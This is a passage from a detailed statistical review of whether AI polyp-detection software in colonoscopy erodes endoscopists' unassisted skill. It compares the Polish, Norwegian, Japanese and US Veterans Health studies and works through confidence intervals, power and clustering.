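| Experienced (6) | 304/1,075, 28.3% (25.6 to 31.0) | 291/1,088, 26.7% (24.1 to 29.4) | 284/1,045, 27.2% (24.5 to 29.9) |
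| All (13) | 520/1,753, 29.7% (27.5 to 31.8) | 548/1,739, 31.5% (29.3 to 33.7) | 457/1,521, 30.0% (27.7 to 32.4) |

CADe helped the inexperienced endoscopists while it was on. All seven had a higher rate with it than before, and the odds ratio was 1.43 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.84) after adjustment for differences between patients. The experienced endoscopists did not benefit. Three of the six had a higher rate with CADe and three had a lower one.

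Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors may have been less willing to rely on the software. Some endoscopists found its sound disturbing, and false alarms could be tiring. But experience does not always cancel the benefit. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes an American study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in which the same product raised detection at every skill level.

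Because the experienced group showed no benefit from the software, it is also a weaker test of deskilling. If these doctors largely ignored the boxes and searched as before, they had little opportunity to become dependent on them. We could then learn little from their results about doctors who do rely on the software.

### Did the gain last?

The endoscopists would show learning if they did better without CADe after using it than they had before. The inexperienced group's rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this may reflect which endoscopists did the most examinations in the final phase. One of the seven did 132 and another did 14, and those who did the most tended to have started with higher rates.

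If each inexperienced endoscopist had found polyps at the same rate in the final phase as in the first, the group would have found them in about 170 of the 476 patients. They actually found them in 173, so almost the whole rise came from a change in who was doing the colonoscopies. Pedersen and colleagues' statistical model, which allows for differences between endoscopists, gives an odds ratio of 1.03, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.34.

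If the same endoscopists had kept their rates from the CADe phase, they would have found polyps in about 205 of the 476 patients. The benefit seems to have ended when the software was removed. The trial cannot rule out some learning, though, because an odds ratio of 1.34 would mean a rise of nearly 7 percentage points from the starting rate. The experienced endoscopists had not improved with CADe, so they had no gain to retain.

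### Did unassisted detection fall?

Among the experienced endoscopists, the rate fell from 28.3% before CADe to 27.2% after it, a change of −1.1 points (interval −4.9 to 2.7). If each had kept their original rate, they would have found polyps in about 303 of the 1,045 patients in the final phase, but they found them in 284. By this comparison, the fall was slightly larger, at 1.8 points, though it could still easily be due to chance. The model's odds ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) for this group and 0.95 (0.82 to 1.11) for all 13 endoscopists.

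Pedersen and colleagues also looked at each endoscopist individually. Among the experienced ones, the rate after CADe was lower for three and higher for three. Among the inexperienced ones, it fell for three, rose for two and stayed about the same for three. The researchers label these doctors "deskilled" or "upskilled", which is too strong for such small numbers. One "deskilled" endoscopist's rate fell from 22.9% to 17.6%, but the second figure is 3 patients out of 17, and one more patient with a polyp would have turned the fall into a rise.

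If nobody's skill had changed, chance would produce a roughly even split between rises and falls. The same split would appear if some doctors had become worse and others better. Pedersen and colleagues first take the split as a sign that there was no overall effect, then warn that this is hard to conclude because skills can change over time anyway.

### No evidence of harm and evidence of no harm

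Pedersen and colleagues accurately conclude that they observed no deskilling. This is weaker than claiming that CADe does not cause deskilling. How reassuring it is depends on the largest fall in performance that the confidence interval includes.

For the experienced endoscopists, the lower limit of the odds ratio is 0.76. Their odds of finding a polyp before CADe were 304/771, or 0.394. Multiplying by 0.76 gives odds of 0.300, or a detection rate of 23.1%. The trial therefore does not rule out a fall of about 5 percentage points, from 28.3% to 23.1%. In about five of every 100 patients, these doctors could be finding no sizeable polyp where they would once have found at least one. The same calculation gives a possible fall of about 5 points for the inexperienced endoscopists and 4 points for all 13 together. Larger falls are hard to reconcile with the data, so the trial is evidence against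 a large, lasting loss.

Even these limits may be too optimistic for endoscopists in general, because the model, like the Polish one, assumes that CADe exposure affects all endoscopists in a group in the same way. A cruder method treats each of the six experienced endoscopists as a single observation and averages their changes. The average is a rise of 0.5 points, with an interval from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 8. This method exaggerates the uncertainty somewhat, because it gives an endoscopist with 47 final-phase examinations as much weight as one with 260, but six doctors are still too few to draw firm conclusions about others.

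Researchers who want to show that harm is absent usually run a non-inferiority trial. Before it starts, they choose a margin, the largest worsening they would accept. They claim success only if the whole confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of that margin. *Starting Surveillance Colonoscopy After High-Risk Adenoma Removal* (Barbor, 2026) reports on one such trial, EPoS II, which tests whether patients who have had high-risk adenomas removed can wait five years instead of three for their first follow-up colonoscopy without doing worse.

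The Norwegian trial had no such margin. The experienced group's result would have passed with a margin of 6 points but failed with one of 3. Choosing a margin now wouldn't settle the matter, because whoever chose it would already know the result. A sensible margin would have to be based on how much a lower detection rate harms patients.

### What could hide a loss of skill

The patients changed between the first and final phases, especially in the inexperienced group. Their median age rose from 56 to 61. The share with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom the endoscopists found fewer polyps, fell from 25.8% to 15.1%, and the share who came for a check-up after earlier polyps or cancer rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. All three changes would tend to raise the detection rate, while a slight rise in the share of women would tend to lower it. On balance, the inexperienced endoscopists probably had more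 polyps to find in the final phase, so an unchanged detection rate could hide some loss of skill.

Pedersen and colleagues say that they adjusted for such differences, but the odds ratios they print for this comparison are not adjusted for them. They put a factor into the full model only if it was associated with detection on its own, with a *P* value below 0.1. The change from the first phase to the final one did not meet that threshold, so the table has no patient-adjusted estimate for it. It would have been better to keep the phase in the model regardless, because the trial was designed to study its effect.

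This matters less for the experienced endoscopists, whose patients had a median age of 59 in both phases. Fewer of their patients came for a check-up after earlier polyps or cancer (8.0%, down from 11.4%), which would by itself lower the detection rate a little and could explain part of the small fall.

Doctors in the inexperienced group might also be expected to improve with practice, with or without AI, and their examinations in the first and final phases were about 17 months apart on average. If practice had raised their detection rate by 4 percentage points and CADe exposure had lowered it by 4, the trial would have shown no change. Pedersen and colleagues recognize this problem, but they found no significant effect of time on detection. They also cite a study in which trainees' ADR stayed level after their first 300 colonoscopies, so the gain from practice may have been small. Still,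 the trial had no comparison group that never used the software, so its results cannot separate the effect of practice from the effect of CADe.

The evidence against skill loss is weaker for the nonexperienced endoscopists, who had the fewest final-phase examinations, the largest change in patients and the most to gain from practice. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. Pedersen and colleagues therefore seem to single out the wrong group when they write that the results argue against an erosion of skills "at least for nonexperienced endoscopists". They acknowledge that the small numbers may have hidden modest effects, though they mention this when discussing learning.

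They also recommend giving priority to trainees and early-career doctors when hospitals introduce CADe. The improvement during the middle phase supports this for immediate detection, but it does not rule out never-skilling, because the trial had no complete beginners and no group that trained without the software. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a pooled analysis from October 2026, names how training with CADe affects later work without it as the priority for research.

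The endoscopists had modest exposure to AI. Nine of the 13 did between 82 and 107 colonoscopies with CADe, one did 69, and only three did more than 200. This may be too few procedures to change habits that experienced doctors have built up over thousands of examinations. Doctors will use the software far more in hospitals that adopt it permanently.

The study could also have missed a temporary loss of skill because of when the measurements were taken. The experienced endoscopists did their final-phase examinations, on average, about four months after their examinations with CADe. If they had paid less attention in the first weeks without the software and then recovered, the average for the whole phase would barely reflect the lapse. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using CADe. They could have looked for this by comparing each doctor's first few dozen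 examinations after CADe with the later ones, although the numbers would have been small.

The researchers also list limits on how widely their results apply. They tested only one product. Precancerous changes can look different in patients with inflammatory bowel disease, and the software's training images may not have included such changes. There is also no agreed definition of an experienced endoscopist, and the study's threshold of 1,000 colonoscopies is much lower than the career totals of many senior doctors. All the doctors in the Polish study had done more than 2,000.

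### Reception and shared authorship

No letter criticizing the trial seems to have appeared in the six months after publication. Reviews have begun to mention it. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, from September 2026, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, citing an observational study that suggested lower unassisted detection and a prospective trial that found neither upskilling nor deskilling. Pedersen and colleagues planned the phases in advance, which let them include a period after CADe, but they had no control group.

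The two studies also share an author, Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo. He is second of seven authors on the Norwegian paper. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, a page from the University of California, San Francisco, lists him last of 21 on the Polish paper, a position medical journals usually give to a senior researcher. Mori is also an author of a Japanese study of the same question, which Wakamura, Mori and Baba (2025) presented in a conference abstract.

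Mori worked on both studies, so it is hard to see them as the work of rival camps for and against AI. The Norwegian data are a separate test because the doctors, patients and software were different. The interpretation is less independent, because Mori was among the colleagues who joined Pedersen in suggesting that the Polish effect may be temporary, and he also helped to produce the Polish result.

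## Longer and larger studies from Japan and the United States

The Polish and Norwegian studies both tested fairly limited exposure to AI, but hospitals that buy the software will use it for years. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at a Japanese hospital for three years, from January 2021 to December 2023. The journal Endoscopy published it online in July 2025, about three weeks before the Polish paper appeared, so it was not a response to that paper.

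The hospital was Showa University Northern Yokohama Hospital. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both earlier studies, lists it as one of his two affiliations on the Polish paper.

### Three years in Yokohama

The hospital installed CADe in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The same endoscopists worked with and without the software, so they performed their unassisted colonoscopies during a period when they were also using AI, as in Poland. Okumura and colleagues started with 18,962 patients and excluded 13,245, including emergency cases, people with known polyps or inflammatory bowel disease, and everyone examined by a novice.

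They then used propensity score matching. From each patient's recorded characteristics, they estimated how likely that patient was to have a colonoscopy with CADe. They paired each patient who had CADe with one who did not but had a similar estimated likelihood, and dropped patients without a match. This left 2,356 patients in each group.

Matching, like assignment by date in Poland, makes the comparison between examinations with and without AI fairer, but it does not do the same for the comparison over time, which is the one that matters for deskilling.

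The researchers tracked detection with a cumulative sum, a running score that shows whether results are drifting. In its simplest form, the score after *n* patients is

*S*ₙ = (*x*₁ − *p*₀) + (*x*₂ − *p*₀) + … + (*x*ₙ − *p*₀)

Here *x* is 1 for a patient with an adenoma and 0 for a patient without one, and *p*₀ is a target rate. With a target of 25%, each patient with an adenoma adds 0.75 and each patient without one subtracts 0.25. An endoscopist who finds adenomas in 10 of 40 patients ends at zero, and one who finds them in 12 of 40 ends at +2. The curve climbs while detection is above the target and steepens when detection improves.

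Okumura and colleagues called endoscopists high detectors if their ADR was at least 25% before the hospital introduced CADe, and low detectors if it was lower. Both groups improved in the rooms with CADe. In the rooms without it, the high detectors' learning curve accelerated and the low detectors' curve did not change significantly. The researchers concluded that unassisted detection had not declined overall.

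How much the high detectors improved is less clear. The paper says they "maintained a higher ADR", whereas *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), a short summary that gives the number of endoscopists as 53, says their ADR continued to improve. A cumulative sum can obscure this difference. If the target is 25% and an endoscopist's rate falls from 35% to 30%, the curve still rises, but less steeply.

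Even so, the result is evidence against a gradual loss of skill. If relying on the software had made the endoscopists search slightly less well each month, a decline should have shown within three years. Regression to the mean cannot explain the high detectors' result, because it would have lowered their rate. It would have raised the low detectors' rate, though, which could have masked a decline, so their flat curve is slightly less reassuring.

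Detection could also have risen despite a loss of skill from reliance on CADe, if three years of practice improved the endoscopists' skills by more. Pedersen and colleagues criticize the Japanese study on this point and recognize the same problem in their own trial.

A curve covering all three years could also hide an early drop. In the Polish study, the fall in detection appeared within about three months. If detection in Yokohama had fallen similarly in early 2021 and then recovered, the curve might still look like steady learning.

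An editorial from October 2025, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, nevertheless called the study "the first robust evidence that long-term CADe use does not deskill endoscopists". That claim is too strong for an uncontrolled study at one hospital. The editorial notes that the study included no beginners and that developers of CADe systems were among its authors. It also describes the fall in the Polish study as largest among less experienced endoscopists, although all the Polish doctors were highly experienced.

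### More cancers in the rooms without AI

In a letter published in Endoscopy in February 2026, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) drew a more worrying conclusion from the Japanese data. They accepted that the study made deskilling look like less of a problem, at least in Japan, but noted that endoscopists had found significantly more of the serious lesions in the group without CADe. This was true of adenomas of 6 to 9 millimetres, adenomas of 10 millimetres or more, adenomas with high-grade dysplasia (cells that already look close to cancerous) and invasive cancers.

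Henry and East suggested that CADe distracts endoscopists from dangerous lesions by drawing their attention to trivial ones. They argued that the differences were too consistent, and the *P* values too low, for the results to be due to chance. If they are right, the harm occurs while the software is running and involves no loss of skill. A higher ADR with CADe also might not mean better protection against cancer.

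Okumura's *Reply to Henry and East* gives both counts and percentages. The last column for each lesion below shows the counts divided by the 2,356 patients in each group.

| Lesion | Group | Number found | Published percentage | Per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-grade adenoma | With CADe | 72 | 3.0% | 3.1 |
| High-grade adenoma | Without CADe | 79 | 4.6% | 3.4 |
| Invasive cancer | With CADe | 16 | 0.7% | 0.7 |
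| Invasive cancer | Without CADe | 31 | 1.8% | 1.3 |

The published percentages for the group without CADe fit a denominator of about 1,720, not 2,356 patients. The most likely explanation is that they are shares of all the lesions found, and that endoscopists found fewer lesions in total without CADe. Calculating them this way also gives *P* values close to the published ones.

If so, much of the contrast that alarmed Henry and East is an artefact. By adding many tiny polyps to the total, CADe would lower the percentage of serious lesions even if endoscopists found just as many serious ones. Per patient, the difference in high-grade adenomas is only 0.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 1.3). The difference in cancers shrinks to 0.6 points, but its interval stays above zero (0.1 to 1.2).

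Okumura argued that the numbers were small and that patients in the two groups probably differed in ways the matching had not captured. The cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres in diameter, so endoscopists should have seen most of them with or without software. This argument is persuasive because, although an endoscopist occupied with a tiny polyp could overlook a two-centimetre tumour, it seems more likely that one group simply included a few more patients with cancer. Okumura also reported that the rate of advanced growths of all kinds did not differ significantly, at 4.1% with CADe and 4.7% without.

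The reply also suggests that endoscopists did well without CADe because they had learned from using it. This does little to explain the gap, since the same endoscopists would have used any new skill in rooms with and without CADe.

### American hospitals with and without the software

The Polish, Norwegian and Japanese studies all lacked a comparison group of endoscopists who never had CADe. A much larger American study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), had one. The researchers analysed more than 334,000 colonoscopies at the Veterans Health Administration, the public health system for American military veterans. They chose facilities at random to receive GI Genius, the CADe device also used in Norway, between October 2022 and February 2023. They assigned each of the other facilities a random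 date so that its records could also be divided into before and after periods.

| Facilities | ADR before | ADR after | Change in points (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 with CADe (269 endoscopists) | 50.7% of 71,594 | 54.9% of 35,399 | +4.2 (3.5 to 4.7) |
| 97 without CADe (547 endoscopists) | 51.8% of 151,792 | 51.1% of 75,415 | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.3) |

Having the devices raised the odds of finding an adenoma by 22% after adjustment for differences between patients, endoscopists and facilities (odds ratio 1.22, interval 1.15 to 1.28). The devices did not significantly improve detection of other lesions, including cancers and sessile serrated lesions.

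Dominitz and colleagues divided the endoscopists into five groups by their earlier ADR, and every group improved to a similar extent. Dominitz had expected the weaker ones to gain more. He said in GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* that even endoscopists who started above 65% had improved. Among those who started below 40%, 55% reached that level after their facility got the devices, compared with 20% at facilities without them. The latter figure shows how much individual rates can change without the devices.

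Dominitz and colleagues knew which facilities had CADe but not whether the endoscopist had switched it on for a particular colonoscopy. In a survey of 124 endoscopists, about three-quarters reported using it in more than 80% of their screening and follow-up examinations. The 54.9% therefore combines assisted and unassisted colonoscopies in unknown proportions, and the study did not measure how endoscopists who had used the devices performed without them.

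Such an average can hide a large loss of skill. Suppose endoscopists used CADe in 80% of colonoscopies. If their unassisted ADR had stayed at 50.7%, an ADR of 56.0% with CADe would give the observed average. If their unassisted ADR had fallen by 6 points to 44.7%, an assisted ADR of 57.5% would give the same average. The researchers therefore describe the effect on deskilling as undetermined. Dominitz compared the question to asking whether drivers who get used to blind-spot warnings have more accidents in a car without them.

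The study provides some evidence against a broad decline in care. After AI was introduced, the combined detection rate for examinations with and without it rose at the American facilities, whereas in Poland it fell. If the devices had made endoscopists hurry or clean the bowel less thoroughly in every examination, the software would have had to offset that effect and still add 4 points.

### What the facilities without devices can show

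ADR fell by 0.7 points at the 97 comparison facilities, which did not introduce AI. This small fall was statistically significant because the facilities performed so many colonoscopies. If they had bought new equipment on their assigned dates, a simple before-and-after comparison would have made the equipment look harmful. The fall was far smaller than the one in Poland, but an average over 97 facilities is a poor guide to how much ADR at four clinics might vary from one season to the next.

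These facilities could also have been the comparison group in a direct test of deskilling. The Veterans Health Administration could have switched off the devices at the 42 equipped facilities for some weeks and compared their change in ADR since the start with that of the other 97. A larger fall at the equipped facilities would have been strong evidence of lost skill, because ordinary drift would have affected both groups. The opportunity for such a test is closing because, according to GI & Hepatology News, the organisation has used the results to justify buying CADe for all its facilities, which have about 155 endoscopy units.

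### Did weakened comparison groups inflate AI's benefit?

The unexposed American endoscopists also help test a suggestion Mori made when the Polish paper came out. In The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, he said the doctors in earlier randomized trials "may have been negatively affected by continuous AI exposure". If so, AI would have looked better in those trials than it was.

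The argument amounts to a simple sum:

measured gain = true gain + loss of unassisted skill

The true gain from CADe is the ADR with CADe minus the unassisted ADR before any exposure. In the Polish data from Budzyń and colleagues, ADR was 25.3% with CADe and 22.4% without it after exposure, a measured gain of 2.9 points. Measured against the earlier unassisted rate of 28.4%, the true gain would be −3.1 points, and the loss in unassisted ADR would be 6.0 points. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomized trials in which ADR was 44.7% with CADe and 36.7% without it, a gain of 8 points. If the unassisted rate in those trials was 6 points below its pre-exposure level, only 2 of those 8 points would be a real benefit.

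This calculation assumes that the fall in detection in the Polish study was due to deskilling and not a change in the patients. Zhou also objects that the idea is hard to support without knowing, for each trial, whether the endoscopists doing the unassisted colonoscopies had been using AI. Detection rates in the control groups cannot show whether they had, because the rates vary too much between trials for a difference of 6 points to be noticeable. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, note that these rates have ranged from 8.2% to 68.1% in randomized trials.

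Studies in which the comparison group could not have been weakened are more informative. At the American facilities with CADe, ADR rose by 4.9 points relative to the facilities without it. Mori's explanation cannot account for this gain, because exposure to the study's devices cannot have lowered detection at facilities that did not receive them. It also cannot explain the gain among the inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists, whose detection rate with CADe was 7.6 points higher than their own rate before they had used it.

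The American gain is smaller than the 8 points in the pooled trials, so the trials may have exaggerated the gain somewhat. But endoscopists at the equipped facilities did not always use the software. If they used it in 80% of colonoscopies and their unassisted detection stayed the same, the gain in the assisted ones was about 6 points. Endoscopists in trials may also work differently because they know researchers are watching them.

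Some before-and-after studies fit Mori's suggestion better. They compare detection with CADe to detection in an earlier period, before anyone had used it, and several found no benefit. Orzeszko and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of non-randomized studies that found no significant difference, and a busy centre where ADR fell after CADe was introduced. Rao, Wanigaratne and colleagues (2026), in *Availability and use of computer-aided detection during colonoscopy*, cite an Australian hospital where ADR was 52.6% before CADe and 52.1% after. But inconsistent use could produce the same pattern. In one study where endoscopists could choose whether to use the software, they switched it on in only 52.1% of colonoscopies.

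Dominitz and colleagues' result deserves more weight than these results because they chose the equipped facilities at random. Weakened comparison groups may have inflated the benefit in some trials, but they are unlikely to account for most of it. Researchers could check this by comparing each endoscopist's ADR in a trial's control group with their ADR before the trial.

### Other measurements of unassisted work

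Few other studies have measured what endoscopists detect unaided after using AI. In a literature search published in October 2026, Sánchez found direct evidence on skill retention only in the Polish study, although the Japanese and Norwegian papers had already appeared. Apart from the Norwegian trial, no 2026 study seems to have reported unassisted ADR for the same endoscopists before and after exposure to AI.

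Rao and colleagues came fairly close. They examined 1,022 colonoscopies by seven endoscopists at a Melbourne hospital, from the six months before CADe became available in July 2023 and the six months after. Four endoscopists used it in most but not all of their examinations, and their combined ADR rose from 29.0% to 41.9%. Two others used it every time, and their combined ADR fell from 64.2% to 58.1%, which could be due to chance. But the researchers relied on nurses' memories to classify how often each endoscopist used CADe, and did not report the unassisted colonoscopies separately. The only endoscopist who never used CADe did 14 colonoscopies in the second period, too few to serve as a comparison.

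Orzeszko and colleagues' study is relevant to never-skilling because it included people who had learned colonoscopy with AI. Three endoscopists in Kraków, Poland, had trained with CADe and three without it, each doing at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers looked at the first 1,000 unassisted colonoscopies that each endoscopist did after training. Those who had trained with CADe had an ADR of 35.5%, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found sessile serrated lesions in more patients (12.5%, compared with 7.1%).

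If training with AI caused never-skilling, we would expect the opposite result. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the first group learned to inspect the bowel more carefully because of frequent alerts during training. That group's withdrawal time was about a minute longer, though withdrawal time was missing for 38.2% of examinations.

The result is less certain than the sample of 6,000 patients makes it look. The confidence interval for the difference in ADR, 2.9 to 7.6 points, treats the colonoscopies as independent, but only three people did all the examinations in each group. Orzeszko and colleagues note that ADR among trainees has ranged from 14% to 36%. With differences that large, one naturally careful trainee could account for much of the gap between the groups. The researchers also had not randomly assigned trainees to train with or without the software.

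## Whether the Polish and Norwegian results contradict each other

Budzyń and colleagues found a statistically significant fall in unassisted detection, and Pedersen and colleagues did not. The results could both be right, because the researchers studied different doctors, counted different growths and measured unassisted work at different times, and neither estimate is precise.

In the table, the patient figures for Poland describe the unassisted examinations, and those for Norway describe all three phases.

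| | Poland: Budzyń and colleagues | Norway: Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Retrospective comparison of records from before and after AI arrived | Prospective trial with phases before, during and after AI use |
| Period | September 2021 to March 2022 | November 2021 to June 2025 |
| Endoscopists | 19 at four centres | 13 at three clinics |
| Earlier experience | More than 2,000 colonoscopies each | Six with more than 1,000, seven with 100 to 1,000 |
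| Patients | Median age 61, 58.7% women | Median age 59, 53.9% women |
| Reasons for examination | Unknown 37%, changed bowel habits and similar 32%, follow-up 16%, alarm symptoms 12%, positive stool test 2% | Symptoms 60%, inflammatory bowel disease 13%, follow-up 12%, family history or other screening 5%, other 9% |
| Measure | ADR | Share of colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Starting rate | 28.4% | Experienced 28.3%, inexperienced 31.9% |
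| AI system | Olympus ENDO-AID | Medtronic GI Genius |
| AI exposure | About three months, with AI on some days only; on average 39 analysed AI examinations per doctor | A separate phase with AI; on average 181 examinations per experienced doctor and 93 per inexperienced doctor |
| When doctors worked unassisted | On days without AI, while still using it on others | After the AI had gone |
| Unassisted examinations, before and after | 795 and 648 | Experienced 1,075 and 1,045, inexperienced 678 and 476 |
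| Odds ratio (95% CI) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | Experienced 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), inexperienced 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34), all 0.95 (0.82 to 1.11) |

The nearly identical starting rates of 28.4% and 28.3% are a coincidence, because one counts adenomas of any size and the other counts polyps of 5 millimetres or more.

### Testing the difference

Two results can be close together even if only one is statistically significant. In *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"*, Gelman (2005) warned against concluding that such results differ without testing the difference itself.

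The published intervals contain enough information for the test. The Norwegian group most like the Polish doctors is the six experienced endoscopists. Confidence intervals for odds ratios are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, where each one extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. The standard error (SE) is therefore

SE = (ln upper limit − ln lower limit) / 3.92

For Poland this gives (ln 0.89 − ln 0.53)/3.92 = 0.132. For the experienced Norwegian endoscopists it gives (ln 1.12 − ln 0.76)/3.92 = 0.099. The logarithms of the two odds ratios are −0.371 and −0.073, so they differ by −0.298. The standard error of that difference is

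√(0.132² + 0.099²) = 0.165

Dividing −0.298 by 0.165 gives −1.81, which corresponds to a *P* value of about 0.07. If AI exposure had the same effect in both places, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7 times in 100. Converting the −0.298 difference back from logarithms makes the Polish odds ratio 0.74 times the Norwegian one (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.03).

The answer depends somewhat on which Norwegian endoscopists are compared with the Polish doctors. The same calculation using all 13 Norwegians gives a *P* value of about 0.04, just on the other side of the usual 0.05 threshold. The experienced group is the fairer comparison, because every Polish doctor was highly experienced and the inexperienced Norwegians may have been improving with practice. But because the result changes with the group chosen, it is weak evidence that the studies conflict.

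Saying that the results agree would be equally wrong, because the test for a difference between them has little power. It would have an 80% chance of a significant result only if the true Polish odds ratio were about 0.63 times the Norwegian one. It could easily miss a smaller real difference.

Odds ratios between 0.76 and 0.89 lie inside both confidence intervals. From a starting rate of 28.4%, they correspond to falls of roughly 2 to 5 percentage points. Both sets of data are compatible with a single effect of that size, but also with a real fall in Poland and none in Norway.

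### What studies of this size can detect

Budzyń and colleagues worked from existing records and did no sample-size calculation, but the formula that applies to the Norwegian trial also works here. A study would need about 820 unassisted examinations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. It would need about 3,400 in each period to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 25.4%. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

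The numbers of examinations in the two studies give these chances of a statistically significant result:

| True fall in detection | Poland | Norway, experienced group |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 75% | 89% |
| 3 points | 25% | 34% |

Both studies could probably detect a fall of 6 points, and both would probably miss one of 3.

Because the Polish study had a low chance of detecting a small fall, it may have overestimated the fall it found. In a study of that size, an observed fall must be at least about 4.5 points to be statistically significant. If the true fall were 3 points, the result would be significant only if chance exaggerated the fall by at least half. Significant estimates from small studies are therefore often too large, and larger or later studies tend to find smaller effects. This could explain part of the gap between the Polish and Norwegian results, even if neither team made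 a mistake.

### Allowing for doctors who differ

These calculations treat every colonoscopy as independent evidence, but examinations by the same doctor tend to have similar results. Ten thousand colonoscopies by one endoscopist would show precisely how that person responded to AI, but almost nothing about how others respond.

Researchers allow for this by multiplying the required sample size by a number called the design effect. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients*, a paper meant to help researchers plan studies, gives it as

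1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

Here *m* is the average number of patients per cluster, and in colonoscopy a cluster is one doctor's patients. The ICC, or intracluster correlation, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between doctors.

When each doctor examines many patients, even a tiny correlation between the results of the same doctor's patients can substantially increase the number of colonoscopies a study needs. *Effect of an E-learning resource on endoscopists' proximal serrated polyp detection rate* describes a randomized trial of online teaching, designed to detect a rise in that rate from 10% to 12.5%. Without clustering, the trial would have needed about 2,500 colonoscopies per group. The researchers assumed an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.005 and 100 colonoscopies per doctor, which gives a design effect of about 1.5 and raises the requirement to about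 3,740. That matches their plan for 38 endoscopists per group, which they increased to 48 in case some dropped out.

Both teams compared doctors with themselves. This removes steady differences between doctors, but not differences in how much each one changes after using AI. Neither paper reports how much of the variation comes from the second kind of difference.

The allowance would be fairly small for the Polish study, because 19 doctors did only about 38 unassisted examinations each per period. It would be larger for the experienced Norwegian group, in which six doctors did about 177 each per phase. More examinations by the same six doctors would have added little, but including more doctors would have helped a lot.

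The true figure could be higher or lower than the 0.005 from the teaching trial. If it is 0.005, the chance of detecting a 6-point fall would drop from 75% to 67% in Poland and from 89% to 64% in Norway, so the Norwegian trial would no longer be more likely to detect it. The *P* value for the difference between the studies would rise from 0.07 to about 0.13, and the comparison with all 13 Norwegian doctors would no longer be significant. A new study with 38 examinations per doctor in each period would need about 970 examinations per period to detect a 6-point fall and roughly 4,000 to detect a 3-point fall.

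A cruder check on the Polish data treats each of the four centres as a single observation and gives an average change of −6.3 points, with an interval from −14.2 to 1.6. Four observations are too few for a precise estimate, and this method overstates the uncertainty about these particular clinics, but the wide interval is a reason for caution in applying their result to others.

### Could it be chance?

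Chance is a poor explanation for the whole fall in detection in the Polish study. If nothing had changed between the two periods, a difference that large would appear in fewer than 1 in 100 studies, though this assumes that doctors do not differ in how their detection rates change. Detection also fell at all four centres.

Chance is a much better explanation for the gap between the two studies. If using AI lowered unassisted detection by 3 or 4 percentage points everywhere, estimates of −6.0 in Poland and −1.1 in Norway would both be unsurprising, because each has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. This is even more plausible because statistically significant results, such as the Polish one, tend to overestimate small effects.

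### Changes in Poland other than skill

If the true effect in Poland were as small as the fall in Norway, something else would have to account for about 5 points of the 6-point Polish fall. That amounts to about 32 fewer patients with a detectable adenoma among the 648 whom the doctors examined without AI in the second period.

The suspension of screening, the change of season and the low detection rate on AI days all favour such an explanation. In the Science Media Centre reactions, Venet Osmani suggested that the new ways of working and shifts in resources that often come with new technology might also have played a part. The researchers did not measure these changes. If a clinic reorganised its day when the software arrived, the introduction of AI could lower detection without any doctor losing skill.

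The Norwegian examinations took place over three and a half years, so a single winter or policy change is less likely to have affected the result. The mix of patients changed there too, but mostly among those examined by the inexperienced endoscopists.

Other evidence makes confounding less likely. Adjusting for patients' age group and sex made the Polish fall in detection slightly larger. Detection also fell in all five groups of patients defined by their reason for examination. The falls ranged from 4.2 percentage points among those with changed bowel habits and similar complaints to 20.8 points among those with a positive stool test. None of these falls was significant on its own, and only 32 patients had a positive stool test. Still, a fall in every group makes it unlikely that a change in the mix of reasons produced the overall fall. Patients within each group could still have been healthier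 in the later period.

Confounding is therefore a serious possibility, and the low detection rate on AI days is the strongest evidence for it. But nobody has shown that the patients changed enough to explain a 5-point difference.

### Too little exposure or power in Norway

Too little use of AI probably doesn't explain why the Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. The experienced Norwegian doctors did an average of 181 colonoscopies with AI, while the Polish analysis includes only 734 by 19 doctors, or about 39 each. The Polish doctors did more than that in total, because the analysis leaves out screening patients and the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre. But if a few months of part-time use could lower their detection rate by 6 points, the Norwegian doctors used AI enough for a similar drop to appear.

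However, the two groups may have used the software differently. The experienced Norwegians showed no benefit from it and may have largely ignored it, but there is little evidence that the Polish doctors relied on it more, since their gain on AI days was small and could be due to chance. Zhou reports a lack of benefit in ordinary practice similar to Bergen's at her own American institution, where a three-month trial of GI Genius found no significant difference, with an ADR of 40.1% with the software and 41.8% without it.

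Low power is a good explanation for missing a fall of 3 points, but a weaker one for missing a fall of 6, because the experienced group had perhaps a 64% chance of showing a 6-point fall even after allowing for clustering.

### An effect that depends on circumstances

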